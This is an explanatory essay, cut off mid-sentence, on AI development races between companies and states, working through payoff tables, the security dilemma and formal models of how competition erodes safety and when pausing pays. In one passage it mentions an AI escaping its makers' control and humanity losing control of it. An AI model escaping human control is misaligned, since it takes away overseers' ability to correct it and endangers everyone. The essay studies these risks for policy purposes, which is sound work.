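# AI races between states and companies: why they start when cooperation fails, and what makes them more or less likely

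## What is an AI race, and what does it mean for cooperation to break down?

An artificial intelligence (AI) race is a contest between companies or states to be first to build very powerful AI, in which each side gains speed by accepting more risk of disaster. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable people, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. The competitors are the few companies able to train the most advanced systems and the governments with an interest in the outcome, especially those of the United States and China. Here, "project" means any team, private or public, that could build such a system.

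An AI project can race, developing at full speed, or pace, limiting the growth of its AI's abilities to a rate that safety work can match. Cooperation breaks down when projects race even though each would have preferred that they all pace.

Writers often use "race" more loosely than this. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) adopts no common definition, and its editors cite an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate races between the United States and China alone. The narrower sense is more useful here because it requires three conditions that ordinary rivalry can lack.

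One ingredient is a large prize for being first. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, list what the first mover might gain: influence over standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. Another ingredient is a trade-off between speed and safety. A project finishes sooner if it skips tests or moves staff from safety research to training. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, hold that building AGI is faster and easier without regard for its safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman put this trade-off at the centre of the first formal model of an AI race. The last ingredient is the possibility of a shared catastrophe, an accident bad enough to harm rivals who took every precaution as well as the project that took none.

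Phone makers also rush to market, and the first may profit hugely. But the runner-up still sells phones, and a maker whose batteries catch fire pays for the recall and loses customers. AI can depart from this pattern even in everyday business. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes companies that keep the gains from using AI agents without checking what the agents do, while society carries the risk. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

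An arms race is a closer comparison, since losing one can be ruinous and the weapons endanger others. But a missile does its harm when somebody fires it, whereas an AI that escapes its makers' control could do harm as soon as it exists. Hunter Ash, who rejects most worries about AI safety, summarized the safety advocates' view in a passage quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*: "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." Rendall and colleagues therefore add a third danger to the two familiar from past arms races, which are that a rival may overtake and that the competition may set off a war. The third is that humanity may lose control of the AI itself, whoever builds it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further and doubts that the situation is clearly an arms race, because going fast may not benefit even a selfish competitor. Whether it does depends on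 what each side stands to gain and lose, which can be set out using game theory.

### Equilibrium and three payoff tables

An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices in which no side can gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather sit together than alone. If both are at the same shop, neither gains by leaving for the other one. There are therefore two equilibria, one at each shop, and the theory does not predict which one the friends will reach. An equilibrium is stable, but it does not have to be good for anybody.

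*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses a small family of games to study whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more capable successor, which then designs another. The same payoffs fit a choice between racing and pacing by two projects. A project that races gains a benefit of 1, but its racing also causes some expected damage, which both projects suffer equally. A project that paces gains nothing and still suffers any damage its rival causes. If both pace, both get 0.

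Suppose each racing project does damage of 0.75 and the damages add up. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 0, 0 | −0.75, 0.25 |
| **A races** | 0.25, −0.75 | −0.5, −0.5 |

If B paces, A gets 0 by pacing and 0.25 by racing. If B races, A gets −0.75 by pacing and −0.5 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, and B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore race and get −0.5, although both could have had 0 by pacing. Trust does not help, because even a project that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing.

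In another version of the example, the damage rises to 1.5, which is more than the gain from racing, and a second racing project adds nothing to it. Conitzer justifies the second assumption on the grounds that AI of this kind might either always end in disaster or never do so, with nobody knowing which. Two attempts would then be no more dangerous than one.

| Stag hunt | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
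| **A paces** | 0, 0 | −1.5, −0.5 |
| **A races** | −0.5, −1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Here A does best to copy B. If B paces, A gets 0 by pacing and −0.5 by racing. If B races, the damage will happen whatever A does, so A does better to race and get the benefit. It is an equilibrium for both to pace, and also for both to race. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story about hunters, which Jervis (1978) retells in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Everyone eats well if all the hunters stay at their posts and trap the stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Other writers call the game an assurance game or a trust dilemma, since each side will hold back if it is sure that the other will.

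Conitzer prefers an example in which two neighbours share a house that may have been built with extremely flammable materials. If it was, a single candle in either apartment will burn down the whole building. Someone living there alone would never light one. But a neighbour who expects the other to light candles has no reason not to do the same, because it won't change whether the house burns. Conitzer admits that it seems crazy for both to end up lighting candles. The best explanation offered is that they were in the habit of lighting tiny candles without trouble, and then one day the shops had only large ones.

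Conitzer considers only damages that add up and damages that do not, but damages might also compound. Two projects racing each other could each drop precautions that they would have kept if racing alone, or their rivalry could end in war. If one racing project does damage of 0.5 and two together do damage of 2, the payoffs are those of chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

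| Chicken | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 0, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A races** | 0.5, −0.5 | −1, −1 |

A wants to race if B paces, but would rather pace if B races, because −0.5 is better than −1. In two of the equilibria, one project races and the other paces, and each project wants to be the one that races. A project can get this outcome by convincing its rival that it will never slow down, but if both try this, both end up racing. This can also happen by chance. In the version of chicken in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), a driver who yields alone gets −1 and each driver gets −10 in a collision. In another equilibrium of that game, each driver yields at random 90% of the time, so they collide in an average of one encounter in a hundred.

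The prisoner's dilemma and chicken differ only in which outcome is worst for a project. In the prisoner's dilemma it is pacing while the other project races, and in chicken it is both projects racing.

Which table applies depends on beliefs about whether racing would be worth the damage if only one project raced, and about how much damage a second racing project would add.

| | A second racer adds less damage than it gains | A second racer adds more damage than it gains |
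|---|---|---|
| **Racing alone gains more than the damage it does** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **Racing alone gains less than the damage it does** | Stag hunt | Pacing is best whatever the rival does |

In the top left cell, racing is still the dominant choice if each project's damage is only 0.25, but both projects get 0.5 when both race, which is better than the 0 they get by pacing. Somebody who thinks AI is about that dangerous would not see a race as a failure of cooperation. The bottom right cell doesn't describe a failure of cooperation either. With damages of 1.5 that add up, a project that understood its own interest would pace even if its rival raced, so a race could start only by mistake.

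Much of the dispute about AI races is over this grid. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the contest for superintelligence as a trust dilemma, assuming that states put survival first and that a race would endanger it. A popular argument for racing, which Grace set out in a 2023 essay for TIME, is that if a careful laboratory pauses, the future may fall to a reckless one. This is a reason to race only against a rival who is already racing, so on its own it fits a stag hunt just as well as a prisoner's dilemma.

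The tables are crude because they show two equal sides that agree about the danger and choose only once. Real projects choose repeatedly, and Jervis notes that when a prisoner's dilemma is repeated indefinitely, racing is no longer the only rational response. It is less clear how far this applies to AI. Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as a one-time event that ends the game, which leaves no later round in which to retaliate.

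### The security dilemma

None of this requires a greedy or aggressive player. Jervis defined the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make others less safe. The problem is common between states but rare within them, where people can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size also threatened other countries' coasts and trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as directed against them, often overlooking that their own fleet already threatened German colonies and trade.

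AI can easily cause this kind of alarm. A government that trains a system to find weak points in its own networks can also use it to find them in a rival's. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way inspectors count planes or missiles. A rival that sees only a growing programme has to guess its purpose. Even a correct guess can soon become wrong because, as Jervis stressed, leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors to it.

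Anarchy, the absence of a government above states, does not make conflict certain. Jervis expected cooperation to become more likely when states gain more from mutual restraint or lose more from mutual racing, when a state gains less by exploiting a restrained rival, and when each side has more reason to expect the other to hold back. He gave most weight to how much a state loses if it alone holds back. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of arming at the first ambiguous sign.

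### How projects can cooperate, and how cooperation fails

The least demanding form of cooperation is to share information. Rivals tell each other about accidents, dangerous abilities they have found in their systems, or safety methods that work, and otherwise compete as before. Common safety standards are more demanding, because every project has to run the same tests or install the same safeguards, so that none gains time by leaving them out. Vaynman and Volpe propose a selective version, a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards for telling military AI apart from civilian AI. Rivals can also agree to limit the pace of development, and the proposals that Rendall and colleagues survey go as far as a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI. Or they can pool their researchers and computers in a joint project. The members then no longer compete with each other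 to build the AI, though they may still have rivals outside the group.

Any of these can fail before it starts. In chicken, both sides may want a deal and still quarrel over who slows down more. Sometimes nobody considers the deal. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Its author weighed what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, and favoured building without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

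Once an agreement exists, one side may cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side has a reason to cheat however much it trusts the other, so the agreement holds only if cheating is penalized. A government can penalize companies in its own country, but states have no government above them. Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that this is why rival states keep arming when they would all benefit from mutual restraint.

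Cooperation can also collapse without any cheating. In the stag hunt, a hunter may leave his post because he fears that another hunter misunderstands the plan, cannot resist a rabbit, or distrusts a third hunter. Jervis observes that voicing this fear makes matters worse, because the others then expect him to leave and have a reason to leave first, which gives him even more reason to go. Penalties do little to prevent this, since nobody wanted to defect. Verification, which means checking that a rival is keeping to an agreed limit, does help, and *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* treats verification and assurance as the hard part of any treaty in a stag hunt.

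Finally, an agreement may leave somebody out. If the two leading projects slow down together, a third that never signed has time to catch up, so the leaders may decide not to slow down at all. If they merge instead, the outsider sees an alliance forming and has more reason to hurry. Vaynman and Volpe expect the fear of exclusion to draw companies into the cartel they propose, because those outside it could lose lucrative markets. But the same fear gives a state a reason to build alone if the members will not admit it or it cannot accept their terms.

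## Why would a developer cut safety to finish first?

The payoff tables offer only two choices, racing or pacing, but a developer usually has options in between. A company that would never drop all its precautions may still shorten a round of tests when a rival is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each project chooses exactly how much safety to give up. It was first a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was published in *AI and Society* in 2016. Several later models extend it or change its assumptions.

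In the model, n projects compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each project then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The project with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A project gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works. Everybody gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the project gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at e = 0.4, a project regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as just as bad as a disaster.

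The maximum capability, µ, affects how much a project can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety. Safety can change a project's score by at most 1. If µ is 10, the projects usually differ so much in capability that dropping all precautions would not change the winner. If µ is 0.5, the weakest project can beat a fully safe leader by cutting corners.

All the projects choose their safety levels at the same time. The equilibrium depends on what the projects know about capabilities, so Armstrong and colleagues solve for it under three assumptions about that knowledge.

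### If nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no project knows its own capability or any other project's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Since the projects all face the same problem, they choose the same safety level s in a symmetric equilibrium, and each of the n projects wins with probability 1/n.

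Now let one project lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. An extra win is worth se, because the project expects s from winning and only (1 − e)s from letting an equally safe rival win. The gain is therefore ε × se/µ. But the project would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

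se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, every project chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

If e = 1, µ = 2 and every project starts at complete safety, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a project's chance of winning by 0.005, a gain worth roughly 0.005. With two projects, the loss from the added risk is 0.01 × 1/2, or 0.005, so nobody has a reason to cut. With five projects, the loss is only 0.002, so they all cut. As safety falls, winning becomes worth less because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. Projects stop cutting when safety reaches s = 0.4, where the gain has also shrunk to 0.002. The risk of disaster is then 60%, far more than any project wanted.

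### If each project knows only its own capability

A strong project has less need to cut corners than a weak one, so a project that knows its own capability x will choose a safety level s(x) to suit it. The most capable project wins in this equilibrium, and a project with capability x is the most capable with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Lowering safety by ε therefore costs it ε(x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. The gain is again se for each extra win, multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, which is

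ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / ((1 − s′(x))µⁿ⁻¹).

Here s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. If stronger projects spend most of their advantage on extra safety, everyone's scores lie close together, and a small cut carries a project past many possible rivals. Setting the gain equal to the cost leaves se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′(x)), and the solution is a straight line:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

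With two projects and e = 1, each project chooses a safety level of half its capability, so one with capability 0.5 chooses 0.25 and one with capability 2 is completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall risk by averaging over the winner's possible capabilities. With K = en − e + 1, the risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ is less than K, and (K/µ)ⁿ/(n + 1) otherwise.

### If everyone knows everyone's capability

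When capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best project and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − Δ, so trying to overtake is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. It therefore stays back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is larger than e.

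If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower would have to drop to 0.2 to draw level, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Conceding is worth the same, (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.2. At an enmity of 1, conceding is worth nothing, so the follower would take almost any risk to win, and the leader can keep its safety level no higher than the gap.

If µ is less than e, the average risk over the possible gaps is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). If µ is larger, the average risk is the same expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ), which corrects for gaps so wide that the leader is already completely safe.

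The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Projects | Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 (0.33) | 5/12 (0.42) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5/9 (0.56) | 5/12 (0.42) |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Halving both e and µ doesn't change the risk for two projects with no information or with public information, because in those cases the risk depends only on the ratio of µ to e. But with private information the risk rises from 1/3 to 5/9, so it becomes safer for both projects to know everything than for each to know only about itself.

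Private information is so dangerous here because low enmity reduces the risk less when projects don't know each other's capabilities. At µ = 1 and an enmity barely above 0, the risk with two projects is still about 1/3. Each chooses a safety level close to its own capability. A project that chose complete safety could lose to a less able and less careful rival, so it gives up some safety to prevent that. When capabilities are public, the follower knows that it is behind, and at low enmity it has little reason to challenge the leader.

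### What raises and lowers the risk

Armstrong and colleagues draw four conclusions, about the importance of capability, enmity, the number of projects and information.

In every version of the model, risk falls as µ, the importance of capability, rises. With two projects, an enmity of 1 and public information, it drops from 42% at µ = 2 to just under 10% at µ = 10. When µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for projects to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much to change µ, since it depends largely on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage.

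Enmity always adds to the risk, and people have more control over it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. Bova and colleagues apply the model to a windfall clause, a promise by companies to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI. The loser then has less to lose, so the promise has the same effect as reducing enmity. If companies pledge a share τ of the prize, and consider giving that share to good causes d times as bad as a disaster, enmity shrinks to (1 − τ)/(1 − τd) of its original value.

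Suppose two companies pledge half the prize and d is 0.4. Their effective enmity falls to 0.625 times its original level. With e = 1, µ = 2 and public information, the risk of disaster falls from 42% to 28%. Each company's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.40, even though the winner gives half the prize away. Both companies would therefore benefit from signing, provided that both do. The weak point is enforcement, because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a company that won so large a prize might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

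*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models rivalry between three companies that divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The share for safety research is fixed, but a company that moves faster leaves less time for that research to produce results before its AI becomes dangerous. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 75% if the companies race for a commercial prize, 12% if a lottery awards the prize regardless of speed, and 6% if they all follow a common rule designed to maximize their joint payoff.

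The prize has a large effect partly because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at an assumed speed. The effect also depends on each company ignoring most of the danger it creates for the others. If each company took full account of the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 33%.

### Are more competitors more dangerous?

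In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra projects always add to the danger when there is no information or when information is public. The reason is clearest in the no-information case. Cutting safety improves a project's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the project suffers from its carelessness only if it wins, which happens less often in a larger field.

When capabilities are private, more projects can reduce the risk if µ is high enough. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk is about 2% for two projects and 0.5% for five. This is because only weak projects take risks when capabilities are private, and the more projects there are, the less likely it is that the best of them is weak. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra projects will certainly make things worse when µ is low, but by their own formula, adding a third project slightly lowers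 the risk even then if enmity is below 1/7. Neither exception is a good reason to split projects up. Armstrong and colleagues think that splitting them would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new projects somehow did not know each other's capabilities.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competition means more danger. Firms in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and as more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. Once the market passes a critical size, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school: a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win.

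The 2013 model cannot produce that result because it assumes somebody always builds the AI. A disaster is worth 0, the lowest possible payoff, so no project can wish that the race had never begun. The model is therefore a poor guide to whether projects should build powerful AI at all. It only addresses how carefully they will build it if they do.

Giving each firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can improve safety because firms can put more into both safety and speed.

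In Gan's calculations, too, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. In the model, each added company is another rival to take the prize from, and it also reduces the share of the total danger that any one company creates and takes into account. Two companies put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most that the model allows.

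By contrast, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that the danger can be greatest with two rivals. Each player in this model decides how tightly to restrict its own technology, and looser restrictions make the technology stronger. A catastrophe occurs if any player loosens its restrictions past an unknown threshold, which is the same for everyone, as in Conitzer's flammable house. A player that is more careful than the least careful one gives up strength without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all the players are equally reckless.

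The danger to themselves keeps players from loosening their restrictions even further. The benefit of loosening them slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. That is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five, since a small edge is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players. Under Polborn's equilibrium condition, two is the worst number of players as long as a catastrophe would harm a player more than winning instead of losing would benefit it.

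Polborn disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues because they make different assumptions about whether a careless project can do harm if it loses. In the 2013 model, only the winner's carelessness does harm, so each project has less reason to be careful in a larger field, where it is less likely to win. In Polborn's model, a player's carelessness endangers everyone whether it wins or loses, so a larger field does not weaken the reason for care in this way. Gan tried both approaches. When each company's research carries a fixed danger of its own, companies may slow down as more of them join. The total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one company to five, because there are more places where a disaster can start. Polborn's result therefore applies to AI only if the danger is common to all systems, so that extra developers do not add to it. If each developer can fail in its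 own way, having fewer developers is probably safer.

### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that projects are always safest when they know nothing about anybody's capability, including their own. At maximum enmity, private information is at least as safe as public information. At lower enmity, public information can be safer, as in the example with e = 0.5 and µ = 1, but only while µ is low.

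As µ grows, private information becomes much safer than public information. With two projects, e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% if capabilities are private and 9.7% if they are public. When capabilities are private, the winner cuts safety only if it is weak. That happens only if every project is weak, and the chance of this falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader cuts safety if another project is close behind, and the chance of this falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

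Armstrong and colleagues infer that projects should share more about their capabilities when µ and enmity are both low, and otherwise keep them secret. But they also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The 2016 version, *Racing to the precipice*, says in its abstract that these results can guide policy only if they also hold in more realistic models.

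Armstrong and colleagues assume that each project chooses its safety level once and can never change it. They justify this as a shortcut to the end of a longer process, in which each project cuts its safety a little, its rivals respond, and so on until nobody gains by cutting further. But the same process could run in reverse. If a company's leaders came to believe that their current work was dangerous, they might raise its safety level sharply, and its rivals might follow. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies adjust their speed at every moment, which makes mutual restraint possible if the danger is great enough.

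For the same reason, projects in the 2013 model cannot watch their rivals, reward them for restraint, punish them for cheating, or make promises that others would believe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such promises can help, because if one firm convincingly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way to escape the equilibrium, but their model describes what happens without one.

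The assumption of equal enmity is easier to relax, at least when capabilities are public. The leader chooses the highest safety level that still persuades the follower to stay back, so that level depends on the follower's enmity rather than the leader's. A leader with no enmity will still cut safety if the project behind it is hostile. A more distant project may even matter more than the runner-up. If the runner-up is 0.2 behind and has an enmity of 0.25, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8. But if a third project is 0.3 behind and has an enmity of 1, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3. Polborn, who allows the players to value victory differently, similarly finds that the level of recklessness depends only on the player that most wants to win.

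The model also leaves out learning from other developers' experience. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies firms that decide when to release an AI system whose safety is uncertain. A first-mover advantage can make them release it too early. But a firm may also wait and learn from its rivals' experiments instead of running its own, and competition can then lead to too few releases rather than too many. This applies more to ordinary products than to an AI that could cause an irreversible disaster, because after such a disaster nobody would be left to use the lesson.

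Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck in research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, give the weaker of two states some chance of winning, which also changes how private and public information compare. They find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small advantage is more decisive. Gan also finds that making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and making it twice as decisive raises the chance to 81%. Armstrong and colleagues' assumption is the extreme case, so their figures probably exaggerate the danger.

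Their assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster has the opposite effect. They argue that it is true by definition, since a project whose reckless AI arrived first would have won. That makes sense if the first powerful AI decides the outcome, but less so if several projects have similar systems within a few months of each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter. The more the loser's precautions matter relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state's spending on safety then also protects its rival, which gives each a reason to leave the spending to the other.

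## When is it in a rival's own interest to hold back?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that somebody always builds powerful AI, but some leaders of real projects say they would consider stopping. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

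If racing is dangerous enough, enforcement may matter less, because each project has its own reason to hold back. Three recent models differ on how much danger is enough. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies could keep to a safe pace without a treaty even if the yearly risk of disaster were modest. Roussel and colleagues find that states would accept a moratorium if they thought a catastrophe would be bad enough. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that two states already in a race would keep going however bad the catastrophe would be.

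### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two companies that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed). One unit of capability is a year of full-speed work. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1 units a year. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. While the more capable one is above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. The yearly rate of disaster, called the hazard, can rise as the leader moves further past the threshold. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because AI that is already past the threshold stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

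A company's profits are proportional to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. If α is 0.15 and β is 0.10, profits grow by about 5% a year when both companies race.

A racing company never slows down, but a pacing company adjusts to both companies' positions. Two pacing companies that are level race up to the threshold and then advance at rate g, which keeps the hazard at zero. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. A company that has fallen behind races until it draws level, which adds no danger because the hazard depends only on the more capable AI. The leader chooses when to stop and wait for the other company.

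Suppose the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold, and the companies discount future profits at rate r. If both race from the threshold, their profits grow at rate α − β until a disaster ends them, so each company is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) times its current yearly profit. If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β) but are safe, and each company is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current profit. Pacing together pays at least as well as racing together when

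λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth the companies give up by pacing. With α − β = 0.05 and g = 0.4, profits grow by 5% a year in a race and by 2% at a safe pace, so a hazard of 3% a year cancels the gain from racing. With g = 0.8, profits grow by 4% a year at a safe pace, so a hazard of 1% a year is enough.

This is not the full equilibrium cutoff. It is the hazard at which pacing becomes an equilibrium, but racing also remains one until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth at the rate (1 − g)α, and gets no relief from its rival's progress in return. With α = 0.15 and β = 0.10, the three regions are:

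| Which strategies are equilibria | Yearly hazard if g = 0.4 | Yearly hazard if g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Below 3% | Below 1% |
| Racing and pacing | 3% to 9% | 1% to 3% |
| Pacing only | Above 9% | Above 3% |

In the lowest region the companies would rather race together than pace together, so the race is not a failure of cooperation between them. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, so the race may still be a disaster for everybody else. The middle region resembles a stag hunt, because both companies would prefer to pace together but neither can bring that about alone.

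In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company slightly ahead of its rival slows to a safe pace at the threshold and lets the rival catch up. If the rival then keeps to the safe pace too, both are safe from then on. If the rival races on, the leader has lost its lead and gained only a short period of safety, and its payoff is 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. A company with a small lead can therefore test its rival's intentions with little loss, at least in this example.

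Safety can also fall too far behind for a pause to be worthwhile. With g = 0.4, a discount rate of 10% and a constant hazard of 6%, two evenly matched companies would wait just under five years at most for safety to catch up. If it would take longer, both would prefer to keep racing, because a pause would leave them facing the same hazard for years without any growth.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, so it favours pacing, but it may never remove the racing equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh show this for a hazard that is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance beyond it. Faster safety progress keeps racing companies closer to the threshold, so it makes racing safer too. If the hazard rises gently enough, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1. But fast enough progress does rule racing out if the hazard jumps to a fixed level at the threshold.

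### What if a rival can race unseen?

In the model so far, each company sees exactly how capable its rival is. In practice, companies use new systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a deployment lag L, during which a new system is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger.

A company that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it cannot go faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap. The threat of a race still deters cheating, but less and less as the lag grows. At hazards between the two cutoffs, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. With α = 0.15, β = 0.10, g = 0.4 and a discount rate of 10%, the longest lag that allows pacing is:

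| Yearly hazard | Longest deployment lag |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Pacing is impossible at any lag |
| 3.5% | 1.1 years |
| 4% | 2.2 years |
| 6% | 7.5 years |
| 9% or more | Any lag |

With these numbers, a six-month lag prevents pacing only if the hazard is between 3% and about 3.25%. A given lag would matter more if growth, discounting and the hazard all ran at ten times these rates. Every lag in the table would then be a tenth as long, and 1.1 years would become less than six weeks.

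The assumption that unreleased AI is harmless probably makes cheating look more attractive than it is. If a system could cause a disaster inside the company that built it, a company that cheated would face that danger before earning anything from its lead. Even so, a company that wants to hold back has a reason to let outsiders see its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

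### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

Roussel and colleagues study the size of the disaster instead of its yearly rate. In their model, two states choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. Each state loses C in a catastrophe, and C can be larger than 1. The chance of a catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

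The better-resourced state usually wins, but not always. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. This is a logistic curve, which starts at 50% when the states are level and approaches 100% as the lead grows. A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost equivalent to an extra lead of 0.15. With σ = 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the two were level.

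If its rival pauses, a level state with W = 1 gets 0.5 by pausing too. By racing, it gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls below 0.5 once C reaches about 1.6. A moratorium is then in each state's own interest, provided that the other observes it. If the rival races, pausing becomes worthwhile only when C is about 8.9. A smaller prize or a less predictable race lowers both values:

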